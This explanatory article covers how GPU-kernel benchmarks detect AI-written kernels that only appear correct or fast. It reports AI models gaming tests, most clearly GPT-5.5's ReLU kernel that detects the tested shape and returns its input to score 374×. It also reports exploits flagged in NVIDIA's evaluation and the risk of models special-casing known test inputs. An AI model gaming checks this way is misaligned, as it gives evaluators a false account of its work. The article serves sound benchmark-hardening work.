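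The revision did not remove every constant output. Zhang and colleagues found their three zero tasks in 2026, in a copy of the benchmark that already had v0.1's larger inputs. The lab had chosen the new sizes so that Level 1 and 2 tasks would take between 1 and 15 milliseconds on an H100, but some outputs shrink as the input grows. For example, a softmax's outputs are ten times smaller on average when it runs over ten times as many numbers.

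Agarwal and colleagues found four of the first 60 Level 1 tasks where a tensor of zeros passes the standard check in BF16. In two of those four, it also passes in FP32.

| Task | Largest correct output | Zeros pass in FP32 (tolerance 0.0001) | Zeros pass in BF16 (tolerance 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23, softmax | 0.000004 | yes | yes |
| 37, Frobenius normalisation | 0.00004 | yes | yes |
| 53, minimum | 0.0036 | no | yes |
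| 39, L2 normalisation | 0.0068 | no | yes |

They excluded these four tasks from all their success rates, so their results cover 56 tasks instead of 60. Passing one of the four does not show that a kernel computes anything.

Two of these problems seem to have arisen in the revision. Task 39, L2 normalisation, divides a vector by its Euclidean norm, so the output values usually get smaller as the number of elements grows. In Lange and colleagues' analysis of the original benchmark, some of the task's outputs were still larger than 0.01. Task 53, which finds a minimum, is not on their exclusion list. The newer tests draw numbers between 0 and 1, and the smallest of many such numbers is nearly always close to zero.

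### Measuring error relative to the output

Softmax and L2 normalisation are useful operations, and a better error measure can test them properly. Agarwal and colleagues rechecked every claimed speedup with the relative Frobenius error. The Frobenius norm of a tensor is the square root of the sum of its squared elements. If *y* is the reference output and *ŷ* the candidate's, the error is

‖ŷ − y‖ ÷ ‖y‖

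Multiplying both outputs by the same number leaves this ratio unchanged, so the test is equally strict for large and small outputs. A tensor of zeros has an error of 100% unless the reference is also zero. Agarwal and colleagues required an error below 2% in BF16.

The softmax kernel with the 1.741× speedup produced outputs 384 times too large, a relative error of about 38,300%. The 283× kernel left out nearly all of the output, so its error is close to 100%.

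Dividing the error by the size of the whole tensor also keeps tiny rounding errors from looking enormous where the correct value is close to zero, as they can when elements are compared one at a time. An earlier version of Agarwal and colleagues' check allowed divisors as small as 10⁻¹², which made three correct convolution kernels appear wrong by a factor of 10¹¹.

They had another false alarm when they forgot to reset the random seed before creating the candidate's weights. The reference and the candidate then had different weights, so correct convolutions showed errors of about 140%. Two unrelated tensors of similar magnitude are expected to differ by about √2 times that magnitude, or 141%. An error near this value may point to a fault in the test rather than in the kernel.

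A single error figure for a whole tensor can be low even when a small region of values is wrong. If a tensor has a million elements of similar size, a kernel could leave almost 400 of them at zero and still have an error below 2%. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also required the largest individual error to be less than 5% of the largest reference value. They also checked how much of the output the kernel had written and, where possible, tested a property that the correct output must have, such as softmax rows adding up to 1.

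Relative error does not help with tasks whose correct output is constant. A kernel that writes 1/*n* for the mean of a softmax has no error, and in tasks 80 and 83 the relative error formula divides by zero.

Benchmark designers can avoid some of this trouble by comparing the size of a task's outputs with the tolerance before they release it. Agarwal and colleagues did this for their own 12 kernels from recommendation systems. In the first draft, one task's largest output was 0.0125, barely above the BF16 tolerance. They changed the initial weights, and every task's largest output is now at least 38.9 times the tolerance.

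### The shortest possible running time

Comparing a kernel's time with the hardware's minimum doesn't depend on the output values at all. A GPU can do arithmetic and move data at the same time, so the slower of the two determines the limit:

minimum time = max(operations ÷ peak operations per second, bytes ÷ peak bytes per second)

In the Stanford lab's example, multiplying two 4096 by 4096 matrices in BF16 on an H100 takes at least 0.138 milliseconds of arithmetic. That figure is based on 2 · 4096³ operations, because each of the 4096² output elements needs 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions.

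The GPU also has to read two matrices and write one, which comes to about 100 million bytes at two bytes per element. The H100's memory can move 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so this takes about 0.03 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes longer, so it sets the minimum runtime. Real kernels take more time because they never sustain the peak rate for the whole run.

For softmax, moving the data usually takes longer than the arithmetic. In BF16, the task with 4,096 rows of 393,216 numbers requires reading 3.2 billion bytes and writing as many. Agarwal and colleagues put the achievable rate of their A100 GPUs at about 1.5 trillion bytes per second, so moving the data would take about 4.3 milliseconds. A kernel that moves all of it could be 283 times faster than the baseline only if the baseline took more than 1.2 seconds.

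A runtime below the limit is a strong reason to inspect the code, but the code may still be correct. For example, the limit for a full matrix product does not apply if one of the matrices is diagonal. A kernel that only scales the rows of the other matrix could in principle produce the right answer in 0.02 milliseconds at the size above, about a seventh of the limit.

### How SOL-ExecBench scores kernels

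*SOL-ExecBench*, which NVIDIA released in March 2026, bases its score on these minimum times. SOL stands for "speed of light", the engineers' term for the hardware limit. A program called SOLAR derives the limit from the PyTorch reference by counting operations and bytes. It assumes ideal fusion, so intermediate results don't add to the memory traffic.

If T is the candidate's time, T_limit the minimum time and T_base the baseline's time, the score for one task is

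S = 1 ÷ (1 + (T − T_limit) ÷ (T_base − T_limit))

Suppose the limit is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 100. A candidate that takes 200 microseconds scores 0.25, one that matches the baseline scores 0.5, one that takes 75 scores 0.67, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. The overall score is the average over all tasks, with incorrect kernels scoring zero.

No task can score more than 1, so a single false result can raise the average by at most 1/235. This makes the average much less vulnerable to extreme results than an average of speedups. The score also measures how much room for improvement is left. In NVIDIA's tests, a kernel's speedup over PyTorch was almost unrelated to its distance from the limit. A kernel could be ten times faster than PyTorch and still take more than ten times the minimum time.

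To validate the score, NVIDIA also reports a correlation of 0.98 between it and the share of the possible time saving that a kernel achieves. This is weak evidence, because the experiment appears to use the PyTorch reference as the baseline. In that case, the score equals 1 ÷ (2 − *h*), where *h* is that share, so a high correlation follows from the definition.

The evaluation program compares each candidate's output with the reference over several random seeds. It checks the output's shape and dtype and rejects unexpected NaN or infinite values. It also rejects an output of all zeros unless the reference is trivial too. A required share of the elements must then match the reference within the separately measured tolerances. Most tasks have about 16 workloads with different sizes, such as batches of 1 to 64, so a kernel has to work at more than one shape.

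NVIDIA also tried to find guessable tasks before release by running an AI optimiser on every candidate problem. When the optimiser gained speed by exploiting an ambiguity in the specification, NVIDIA dropped the problem. This usefully supplements numerical filters because it can find shortcuts nobody thought to test for, but it will miss those that only a stronger model would find.

If a candidate is faster than the limit, NVIDIA reviews both the code and the limit. SOLAR uses the shapes of tensors but not their values, so it can set the limit too high for a task with a legitimate shortcut, such as the diagonal matrix.

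Checking against a minimum time cannot catch wrong code that runs at a plausible speed. Suppose a correct kernel multiplies the two 4096 by 4096 matrices in 0.2 milliseconds. A version that leaves out a quarter of every sum might take 0.15 milliseconds, which is still above the limit of 0.138, so the comparison of outputs has to catch the error.

Many of the exploits in NVIDIA's own tests could have passed as ordinary fast code. NVIDIA's checks flagged 589 submissions, 14.5% of the total. The largest group, 259 kernels, computed in a lower precision than the task required. Such a kernel can gain speed without falling below the minimum runtime, which would trigger a review. Where the best correct kernel takes ten times that minimum, a faulty one could skip most of the work and still avoid review.

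## Testing kernels on hidden input values in KernelBench-Verified

Comparing outputs can expose an error only if the test inputs trigger it. KernelBench's standard prompt includes the function that generates those inputs, which gives the model their exact shape and range of values before it writes any code. In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues, a team from Meta and Stanford University, released KernelBench-Verified, which keeps KernelBench's shapes but also tests each kernel on values hidden from the model.

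### A ReLU kernel that returned its input

The most striking failure in the study is GPT-5.5's ReLU shortcut. The task's input is a 4096 by 393,216 tensor of random numbers between 0 and 1. None of them is negative, so ReLU leaves them all unchanged.

GPT-5.5's code checks whether the tensor has exactly 4,096 rows and 393,216 columns. If it does, the code returns the input without computing anything. For any other shape, it runs a CUDA kernel that computes ReLU correctly. The shortcut scored a 374× speedup, the highest in the study.

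To catch the shortcut, a test has to keep the original shape and change the values, because every other shape leads to the correct kernel. Zhang and colleagues multiplied every input by −1, which makes the correct output zero everywhere. The shortcut still returned its input, with errors of up to 1.0 against a tolerance of 0.001.

A check against the hardware's minimum time would also have flagged this kernel. Reading and writing the whole tensor moves about 12.9 billion bytes, which takes at least 2.7 milliseconds on the NVIDIA H200 used in the study. A kernel that moved all this data could reach a 374× speedup only if the baseline took at least a second.

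Benchmark designers already knew that badly chosen input values could make a task too easy. In February 2025, METR filtered out tasks that tested activation functions outside their useful range, such as ReLU applied to x − 2. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab later added an optional function that draws inputs from several distributions, including some with both positive and negative numbers.

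Zhang and colleagues argue that earlier benchmarks could not catch a shortcut tied to one shape by varying shapes or distributions. They are right about shapes, but the Stanford lab's function would have caught this shortcut if someone had used it at the original size, because about half the numbers in a standard normal distribution are negative.

### The four input sets

Each kernel has to pass on the original inputs and on three altered copies.

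| Input set | Errors it is meant to expose |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | Errors on the standard test |
| Multiplied by 3 | Overflow in exponentials, rounding errors that build up in sums of larger values |
| Multiplied by 0.01 | Underflow, mistakes in dividing by a very small variance |
| Multiplied by −1 | Shortcuts and bugs that depend on the sign |

The researchers multiply only floating-point tensors and leave integers alone. Zeros stay zero, so a triangular matrix remains triangular. They first run the reference on each input set and drop any set that makes it return NaN or infinity or raise an error. This removed only 2 of 1,000 combinations of task and input set. A kernel that fails on any remaining set counts as incorrect, but the researchers time kernels only on the original inputs.

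Negation caught the most failures for every model and at every level. It can expose accidental bugs as well as shortcuts. For example, a kernel that finds the largest number in a row might start its running maximum at 0. This works when all the numbers are positive, but for the row (−3, −1) the kernel returns 0 instead of −1.

Small inputs reveal a different kind of mistake. Normalisation divides by √(variance + ε), where ε is a small constant, often 0.00001, that prevents division by zero. Inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a variance of about 0.083, so leaving out ε changes the result by only 0.006%. Multiplying the inputs by 0.01 reduces the variance to about 0.0000083, slightly less than ε. Leaving out ε then makes the output 48% too large, which the test can easily detect.

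Multiplying the inputs by 3 is a fairly weak test of overflow. The exponential of 3 is about 20, while FP32 can hold exponentials of numbers up to about 88. A softmax kernel that omits the usual protection against overflow would still pass if it received these inputs directly. *AutoKernel* (2026), which describes an automated system for optimising kernels, uses inputs chosen to target each operation's weak point, such as rows of large identical values for softmax.

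The test for signs also has a gap. For tasks like ReLU, three of the four input sets contain only positive numbers and the fourth contains only negative ones. A kernel could check the sign of a single number, then return the input unchanged if it is positive and all zeros if it is negative. This kernel would pass all four sets but be wrong on almost any real data. A tensor with both positive and negative numbers would expose the error.

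New input values do not fix a tolerance that is too large either. Agarwal and colleagues found four Level 1 tasks where a tensor of zeros passes in BF16. Negating the inputs would fix the minimum task, because the smallest of many numbers between −1 and 0 is close to −1. It would not fix the other three, because softmax outputs would still average one divided by the row length, and the two normalisations divide out any change of scale.

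### An honest error in computing a variance

GPT-5.5 also wrote a kernel that fails on the altered inputs without any sign of an attempt to exploit the test. The Level 2 task applies an activation function called Swish, adds a bias and then applies group normalisation (GroupNorm), which subtracts each group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. The kernel computes the variance with the formula

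variance = E[X²] − E[X]²

where E means the average over the group. This is correct in exact arithmetic. It also needs only one pass over the data, since a kernel can add up the values and their squares at the same time. But if the mean is large compared with the spread, the formula subtracts two large numbers that are nearly equal, and rounding can destroy the small difference between them.

Take a group of two numbers, 10,000 and 10,002. Their mean is 10,001 and their variance is 1:

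E[X²] = (100,000,000 + 100,040,004) ÷ 2 = 100,020,002

E[X]² = 10,001² = 100,020,001

Near 100 million, FP32 can represent only multiples of 8. Both results round to 100,020,000, so the computed variance is 0 instead of 1. With ε at 0.00001, the normalised values would be about −316 and 316 instead of −1 and 1. Rounding can also make the computed variance negative, and then its square root is NaN.

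A two-pass calculation avoids the problem. It first finds the mean and then averages the squared distances from it:

variance = E[(X − mean)²] = ((−1)² + 1²) ÷ 2 = 1

This method requires a second pass over the data. Zhang and colleagues also recommend Welford's algorithm, which updates the mean and variance together as it reads each number. They report that frontier models keep using the unstable formula, probably because it needs fewer passes through memory.

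On the original inputs, the GroupNorm kernel's error was below 0.0001. It rose to 0.236 on inputs multiplied by 3 and to 0.089 on inputs multiplied by 0.01. The researchers attribute the first error to cancellation between two large terms and the second to rounding error amplified by a tiny variance.

Their explanation for the first error is incomplete. Multiplying a group by 3 makes both terms and the variance nine times larger, so the loss of precision relative to the variance stays about the same. Swish and the bias could have changed the ratio between the mean and the spread, because neither scales in proportion to the input. A more direct test would add a large constant to the values being normalised. For instance, adding 10,000 to 0 and 2 gives the difficult case above. *AutoKernel* tests normalisation on inputs with near-zero variance, and *RESOLVE* (2026), a validation system for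 GPU kernels, includes cancellation among its ten families of test inputs.

The formula does not always cause problems. GPT-5.5 used it in another fused kernel, for a task that Zhang and colleagues present as a success in BF16. An earlier step in that task limits every value to between −1 and 1, so the mean cannot become very large.

### From 1.43× to 0.88×

Zhang and colleagues tested seven models in May 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5. Each model wrote five kernels per task from a single prompt, without seeing compiler messages or test results. The researchers ran the kernels on an H200 and kept the fastest correct one for each task. They excluded the three Level 2 tasks whose correct output is always zero.

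GPT-5.5's kernels had a geometric mean speedup of 1.43× under the standard evaluation but only 0.88× under the new one, where they were slower than PyTorch on average. GPT-5.5 still had the best result of the seven models, with correct kernels for 98.4% of the tasks and faster ones for 53.0%. No model averaged more than 1× at any of the three levels.

Most of the fall is unrelated to wrong code, because the researchers also changed the baseline by turning on TF32, a mode that speeds up matrix multiplication by using less precise inputs. An FP32 number stores its significant digits in a 23-bit mantissa. According to PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2026), TF32 uses only the first 10 of these bits, so 1.0004 and 1 become the same number. TF32 has the same range as FP32 because it has the same number of exponent bits. It can make large matrix multiplications up to eight times faster by running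 them on the GPU's Tensor Cores, which are circuits built for multiplying small blocks of matrices.

PyTorch leaves TF32 off for matrix multiplication by default but recommends it for networks that do not need full precision. A candidate could therefore gain a large speedup over the standard baseline just by turning TF32 on. Using TF32 in the baseline as well removes this easy gain.

At Level 2, the new baseline alone reduced GPT-5.5's speedup from 1.67× to 0.88×, and the hidden tests then reduced it to 0.85×. At Level 1, the hidden tests reduced the speedup from 1.37× to 1.17×, and the new baseline then reduced it to 0.90×. The ReLU shortcut could account for over a third of the Level 1 drop from the hidden tests, since one false result of 374× among 100 tasks raises a geometric mean by about 6%.

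The researchers also counted how many tasks each change affected.

| Level | TF32 baseline only | Hidden tests only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 26 | 0 | 58 |
| 2 | 32 | 2 | 5 | 61 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 43 |
| All | 53 (21.2%) | 29 (11.6%) | 6 (2.4%) | 162 (64.8%) |

A task counts as affected by the hidden tests if at least one of the seven models wrote a kernel that passed the standard test but failed on the hidden inputs. It counts as affected by TF32 if the new baseline at least halved some model's speedup. The 11.6% is therefore a share of tasks, not the share of kernels that cheated. Most models may have solved an affected task correctly, and the failures include unintentional numerical errors like the one in the GroupNorm kernel. Nearly all the tasks affected only by the hidden tests are in Level 1, where a single operation such as ReLU is easy to skip.

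### What the new baseline measures

The TF32 baseline is fairer to PyTorch, but it may be unfair to some candidates. The models wrote their kernels from the standard prompt, and the researchers then compared the kernels' times with a faster baseline. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this penalises models that sensibly leave matrix multiplication to NVIDIA's library. If such a candidate does not turn on TF32 itself, its multiplication may run in full FP32 precision, and therefore more slowly than the less precise baseline.

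This may have happened in one of the researchers' own examples, which multiplies matrices and then applies four smaller steps. GPT-5.5 left the multiplication to the library and fused the rest. The speedup was 0.21× in FP32 and 1.70× in BF16. The researchers explain that BF16 makes the multiplication faster, so the time saved by fusion matters more.

Their timings do not support that explanation very well. They estimate that the TF32 baseline spends about 0.8 milliseconds on the multiplication and 0.15 on the other steps. A speedup of 0.21× means the candidate took about 4.5 milliseconds. Fusing some short steps is unlikely to add that much time, but running the multiplication in full FP32 could. In BF16, they estimate 0.4 milliseconds for the multiplication and 0.15 for the rest, so even removing the other steps would give a speedup of only about 1.4×, not 1.70×.

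PyTorch already uses Tensor Cores for BF16, and the researchers told the models to optimise for this format. With the same four input sets, GPT-5.5 averaged 1.63× in BF16 at Level 2 and 1.12× at Level 3, though only 0.90× at Level 1. Five of the seven models beat PyTorch on average at Level 2. The 0.88× result in FP32 therefore does not show that these models were unable to write fast fused kernels.

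But the BF16 averages cover fewer tasks. GPT-5.5 solved 84.5% of the Level 2 tasks in BF16, compared with 99.0% in FP32, and the averages exclude tasks without a correct kernel. A model can therefore look faster because it failed on slow tasks. When the researchers tightened the FP32 tolerance from 0.001 to 0.0001, GPT-5.5's share of correct Level 1 tasks fell from 99% to 83%, while its average speedup rose from 0.90× to 1.25×. The tighter tolerance had mostly removed slow kernels that sum long rows of numbers, where rounding errors are largest. Speed averages should appear next to the share of tasks they cover.

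Newer models have also overtaken the seven in the study. Agarwal and colleagues independently confirmed speedups for GPT-5.6 on 22 of 56 Level 1 tasks in BF16, with a median of 1.235× on those 22. *AI as a Compiler* (2026) compared models with Triton, a widely used language and compiler for GPU kernels, on FP16 matrix multiplication. GPT-5.5 reached 0.87 times Triton's speed, and GPT-6 Astra matched Triton's.

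Letting a model revise its code also affects its results. In *D2K-Bench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), agents could use up to 350 turns to write, test and improve each kernel. Three frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, produced correct kernels for all 26 tasks, with a geometric mean speedup of 1.69× before they received any expert advice. These tasks differ from KernelBench's, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Still, they suggest that 0.88×, the result of keeping the best of five kernels written without feedback in May 2026, is a poor guide to what AI systems can do when they can test and revise their code.

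### Two AI judges and 453 fast kernels

Zhang and colleagues then looked for wrong kernels that had passed the hidden tests. They collected 453 kernels, written by five models, that had passed on all four input sets and beaten the TF32 baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each judged whether each kernel was legitimate after reading the reference, the kernel's code, and its measured speedup and memory use.

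Neither judge flagged 405 of the kernels, and both flagged six. GPT-5.5 alone flagged another 34, mostly for differences in how those kernels handled NaN and other unusual values. Claude alone flagged eight.

The researchers examined the six kernels that both judges had flagged and decided that two were legitimate. One has a loop over exactly 64 channels, and the other has loops over exactly 128 features, which match the task. A fixed number of steps lets the compiler write out the whole loop in advance and keep more intermediate values in the GPU's fastest storage. CUDA programmers routinely fix loop sizes like this, though these kernels would give wrong results for larger sizes.

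The judges had followed their instructions to consider whether a kernel was correct for arbitrary inputs and not just the tested shapes, but KernelBench requires a kernel to support only the tested shapes. An AI judge therefore needs to know exactly which inputs a kernel must support.

The researchers call the other four genuine hacks, but they are a mixed group. The clearest error is in Kimi K2.6's kernel for hinge loss, a measure of how far predictions are from targets of 1 or −1. The task has a 32,768 by 32,768 matrix of predictions and one target for each column. Kimi's kernel, which scored 8.3×, applies the targets to the rows instead.

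For example, suppose both rows of predictions are (1, 0) and the targets are 1 and −1. The loss for each element is 1 minus the prediction times the target, with negative results replaced by zero. Applying the targets to the columns gives losses of 0, 1, 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5. Applying them to the rows gives 0, 1, 2 and 1, with a mean of 1.

With a billion independent random predictions, however, the two versions have almost the same mean. On the original inputs, they typically differ by about 0.00001, so even a tolerance of 0.0001 would not expose the error. Multiplying all the inputs by a constant does not help, because the inputs remain independent of each other. A test could catch the bug by giving larger predictions to columns whose target is 1.

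GPT-5.5's kernel for cumulative products, which has a 4.3× speedup, is arguably correct. Each output is the product of all the numbers up to that point in the row. The kernel fills the output with zeros and stops working on a row once its running product is exactly zero. Every later product is then also zero, unless the row contains NaN or infinity. But the speedup depends heavily on the test data. The product of random numbers between 0 and 1 becomes too small for FP32 after roughly 100 to 150 numbers, so the kernel can skip nearly all of the 32,768 columns. Most of the speedup would disappear on data whose product does not shrink to zero. The researchers could not detect this with the hidden inputs because they never time kernels on them.

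The remaining two are minor. In one, Gemini 3 Flash replaced a computed length with √32, which is correct unless one of 32 groups of values is zero or almost zero. In the other, Claude Sonnet 4.6 started a recurrent network from zeros instead of random numbers. After 512 steps the difference was smaller than the tolerance, and the speedup was only 1.02×.

The small number of confirmed hacks is encouraging but does not give a reliable error rate. According to the researchers, the eight kernels flagged only by Claude use incorrect algebra for transposed convolutions, but their results happened to fall within the tolerance. If so, these kernels are also wrong, and including them would raise the total from four to twelve. Requiring two judges to agree reduces false alarms but also discards errors that only one of them notices. The researchers also did not report checking by hand a sample of the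 405 kernels that neither judge flagged.

To fix the four kernels, the researchers removed the test inputs, exact sizes and value ranges from the prompts and asked for new code. The new versions did not repeat the errors. This is weak evidence that hiding the inputs prevents such errors, because the models might also have written correct code on a second attempt with the original prompts. The researchers applied the method to only these four tasks because they had to write new descriptions of the input shapes by hand for each one.

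### Keeping the inputs hidden

The four input sets are now public, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that models could learn to anticipate them. Feedback is another risk, because if a model is told that its kernel failed on the negated inputs, it can add a special case for them without fixing the underlying error. The study avoided this by allowing only one round, but most serious attempts to optimise code now use many. The test program could reduce this risk by reporting only whether a kernel passed and by choosing new values each time. The researchers tested only inference, on a single type of GPU, so their results may not apply to training or other hardware.

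They suggest having a language model read each kernel, identify its likely weaknesses and write inputs to expose them. For the ReLU shortcut, the model would only have to detect that the code assumes positive numbers. Avoiding false alarms is harder. *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs* (2026) reports that extreme values exposed 99% of the bugs in a collection of faulty kernels, but also made the test reject 94% of the correct ones. This was mainly because correct kernels returned NaN for inputs containing NaN or infinity, and the test treated every NaN as a failure. A better test would accept NaN wherever the reference returns it.

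## Shape and dimension errors in tensor code

KernelBench-Verified changes the values in its tests but never the shapes, so it cannot expose a kernel that is right at one size and wrong at another. Such errors are easy to make because PyTorch accepts many combinations of tensors with different shapes, and many kernels round sizes up internally. In both cases, a mistake can produce a result with the expected shape and a plausible magnitude.

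### Subtracting tensors of different shapes

PyTorch uses a rule called broadcasting to combine tensors of different shapes. It lines up the two shapes from the right and treats a missing dimension as size 1. Two sizes fit if they are equal or if one of them is 1, in which case PyTorch treats the tensor with size 1 as if it were repeated along that dimension. This is useful for adding a vector of 10 numbers to every row of a 64 by 10 table without making 64 copies of the vector.

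The same rule can turn a simple subtraction into a different calculation. Suppose a model's predictions are 1, 2 and 3, stored as a 3 by 1 tensor, and the targets are also 1, 2 and 3, stored as a tensor of length 3. PyTorch treats the targets as a 1 by 3 tensor and stretches both to 3 by 3. It then subtracts every target from every prediction:

| Prediction | Minus target 1 | Minus target 2 | Minus target 3 |
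|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The squares of these nine numbers add up to 12, so the mean squared error is 12/9, or 1.33. The predictions are perfect, so the error should be 0. The result is still a single number, as a loss should be, so nothing about it looks wrong.

If *p* stands for the predictions and *t* for the targets, the faulty version computes

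variance(p) + variance(t) + (mean(p) − mean(t))²

This formula does not depend on which prediction belongs to which target. If the model predicted 2 every time, the faulty loss would fall to 0.67, half its value for perfect predictions. Training with this loss would therefore push the model towards predicting the average.

As with Kimi K2.6's hinge-loss kernel, testing with independent random predictions and targets can miss the mistake. For 32,768 pairs of numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the correct and faulty results are both close to 0.167 and typically differ by about 0.001, so the faulty result would pass under KernelBench's original tolerance of 0.01. A better test sets the targets equal to the predictions, which makes the correct result 0 and leaves the faulty one near 0.167.

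The hinge-loss task that Zhang and colleagues examined contains a similar ambiguity in the reference. Its input function creates one target for each item in the batch, which suggests that the targets belong to the rows of the prediction matrix. But PyTorch lines up the targets with the columns, and it raises no error because the matrix is square. Kimi K2.6's kernel applied the targets to the rows, so its output differs from the reference's but may be what the task's designer intended. If the matrix had had 1,000 rows instead, PyTorch would have stopped with an error and exposed the problem in the task. Test designers should give different dimensions different sizes wherever the operation allows.

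### Comparison functions also broadcast

A correctness test can miss shape errors because `torch.allclose`, the usual PyTorch function for comparing a candidate's output with the reference's, broadcasts its two arguments before comparing them. NumPy's `allclose` does the same.

For example, a task might average each of 4,096 rows of a million random numbers between 0 and 1, so every correct output is very close to 0.5. If a candidate returns only the number 0.5, its output has the wrong shape, but `torch.allclose` compares that number with all 4,096 correct outputs and accepts it at a tolerance of 0.01. An empty tensor also passes when the correct output is a single number, because there are no elements to compare.

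The test must therefore compare shapes explicitly before it compares values. KernelBench, by Ouyang and colleagues, requires both to match. PyTorch's testing function, `torch.testing.assert_close`, also rejects tensors of different shapes by default. However, a shape check covers only the final output. In the squared-error example, both versions return a single number, so their output shapes match.

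### Padding at the end of a row

Kernels often process data in blocks of a fixed size. Triton requires block sizes that are powers of two, so a kernel that handles a row of three numbers in one block needs a block of four. A mask limits the load to the row's three numbers, and the programmer chooses a filler for the fourth place. The right filler is 0 for a sum, 1 for a product and minus infinity for a maximum.

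Softmax also needs minus infinity, because exp(−∞) is 0 and adds nothing to the denominator. A common mistake is to use 0, which adds exp(0), or 1. For the row (1, 2, 3), the largest output should be

exp(3) ÷ (exp(1) + exp(2) + exp(3)) = 20.09 ÷ 30.19 = 0.665

With 0 as the filler, it is

exp(3) ÷ (exp(1) + exp(2) + exp(3) + exp(0)) = 20.09 ÷ 31.19 = 0.644

The three outputs now add up to 0.968 instead of 1.

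The size of the error depends on how much of the block is padding. In the next table, every number in the row is 0, so all the correct outputs are equal.

| Row length | Block size | Correct output | Faulty output | Absolute error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 1,024 | 0.001000 | 0.000977 | 0.00002 | 2.3% |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 0.000977 | 0.000977 | 0 | 0% |
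| 1,025 | 2,048 | 0.000976 | 0.000488 | 0.0005 | 50% |

At length 1,024 there is no padding, so no input values can expose the bug. At length 1,000, the error is well below KernelBench's current FP32 tolerance of 0.0001. The default tolerances of `torch.allclose` (0.00000001 absolute and 0.00001 relative) would catch it, but they are too strict for many correct kernels.

A length of 1,025 is a good test because it leaves almost half the block empty. But the absolute error is only 0.0005, so a tolerance of 0.001 would accept outputs half as large as they should be. A test needs both an input length that exposes the error and an error measure that suits small outputs.

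### Sarkar's test of 24 kernels

In *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Sarkar (2026) tested this approach on 24 small kernels. Fifteen were correct controls. Sarkar had planted bugs in the other nine, based on mistakes that language models are known to make in such code. Two of the nine were softmax kernels with faulty padding. Others left out a square root, used the wrong constant or overwrote a running total instead of adding to it.

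The method is a form of fuzzing, which runs a program on many automatically generated inputs. Choosing shapes at random would mostly produce invalid inputs, because an operation's tensors must have compatible shapes. Sarkar therefore wrote a schema with named dimensions for each operation. For matrix multiplication, the first input has shape M by K and the second K by N. The test program picks one value each for M, K and N, so the two inputs are always compatible.

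The possible sizes include boundary shapes, chosen to expose errors at the edges of a computation. A row length might be 1, 3, 7, 256 or 1,025. Each kernel ran 30 times in each of two dtypes, FP32 and FP16, for a total of about 1,440 runs across all kernels.

The reference ran on a CPU in FP64, a 64-bit format with about 16 significant digits, and its answer was rounded to the dtype under test. An FP32 reference has rounding errors too, so the tolerance has to cover two sets of errors, and a candidate more accurate than the reference can look worse. FP64 makes the reference's rounding errors negligible. Higher precision does not help if the reference applies the wrong formula, and Sarkar notes that an FP64 calculation may not follow every convention of the PyTorch operation that the kernel replaces.

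The test caught all nine faulty kernels and raised no false alarms on the 15 controls. One of the softmax kernels failed 13 of 30 runs with mixed shapes, none of 10 with only regular shapes, and 6 of 10 with only boundary shapes. Sarkar later added one correct and one faulty attention kernel, repeated the test on five types of GPU, and got the same results on each. This is unsurprising, since the planted bugs are logic errors that do not depend on the hardware.

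A few random shapes are not enough to catch a bug that makes 13 of 30 runs fail. If each run fails independently at that rate, five runs would miss the bug about 6% of the time. The other faulty softmax kernel failed 10 of 30 runs, so five runs would miss its bug 13% of the time and ten runs about 2%.

When a kernel fails, the test program searches for a smaller input that still fails. For one softmax kernel, it found a tensor of shape 1 by 1 by 3, which is small enough for a programmer to check by hand. The program also stores the inputs so that anyone can repeat the failure.

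Sarkar planted the bugs, so the study does not measure how often real AI-written kernels contain them. Its comparison with existing benchmarks is also doubtful. Sarkar reports that a standard check at one shape accepted all nine faulty kernels. One of them computes GELU without its factor of 0.5, which doubles every output. For an input of 1, it returns 1.68 instead of 0.84, an error that even KernelBench's original tolerance would reject. Another uses the wrong slope for negative numbers in LeakyReLU, a variant of ReLU. A benchmark could miss this if its inputs are never negative, but the cause would be the input values rather than the shape.

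### Which shapes find which bugs

Sarkar's companion study, *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs*, compared seven ways of choosing inputs. It used the enlarged collection of 26 kernels, 10 of them faulty, and ran each kernel eight times with each method.

| Inputs | Faulty runs detected | False alarms on correct kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Regular sizes only (128, 256, 512) | 64% | 0% |
| Mixed sizes | 71% | 0% |
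| Mixed sizes, FP32 only | 74% | 0% |
| Mixed sizes, FP16 only | 74% | 2% |
| Boundary sizes only (1, 3, 7) | 78% | 0% |
| NaN, infinity or 0 in 5% of places | 94% | 73% |
| Extreme values | 99% | 94% |

These figures are shares of runs. A kernel counts as caught if it fails even once, so a method can catch every faulty kernel while missing the fault in many runs.

The differences between the shape methods look modest because half of the faulty kernels fail under every method. The planted errors in GELU, SiLU, LeakyReLU and the two normalisations account for 40 of the 80 faulty runs, and all seven methods detected all 40. On the other 40 runs, regular sizes detected 11, mixed sizes 17 and boundary sizes 22. Regular sizes never exposed either softmax bug.

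But small sizes hide some bugs. Attention divides its scores by √D, where D is the length of the vectors it compares. Leaving out this division changes nothing when D is 1 and little when D is small. Boundary sizes exposed this bug in only 25% of runs, compared with 50% for mixed sizes. Likewise, a matrix multiplication that overwrites its running total instead of adding to it still gives the right result when K is 1, because there is only one product to add.

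Sarkar recommends boundary sizes as the standard test. Eight runs per kernel are too few to show that boundary sizes work better than a mixture of sizes, and the attention result is a reason not to use them alone. A safer test includes small sizes, sizes just above and below a power of two, and ordinary large sizes.

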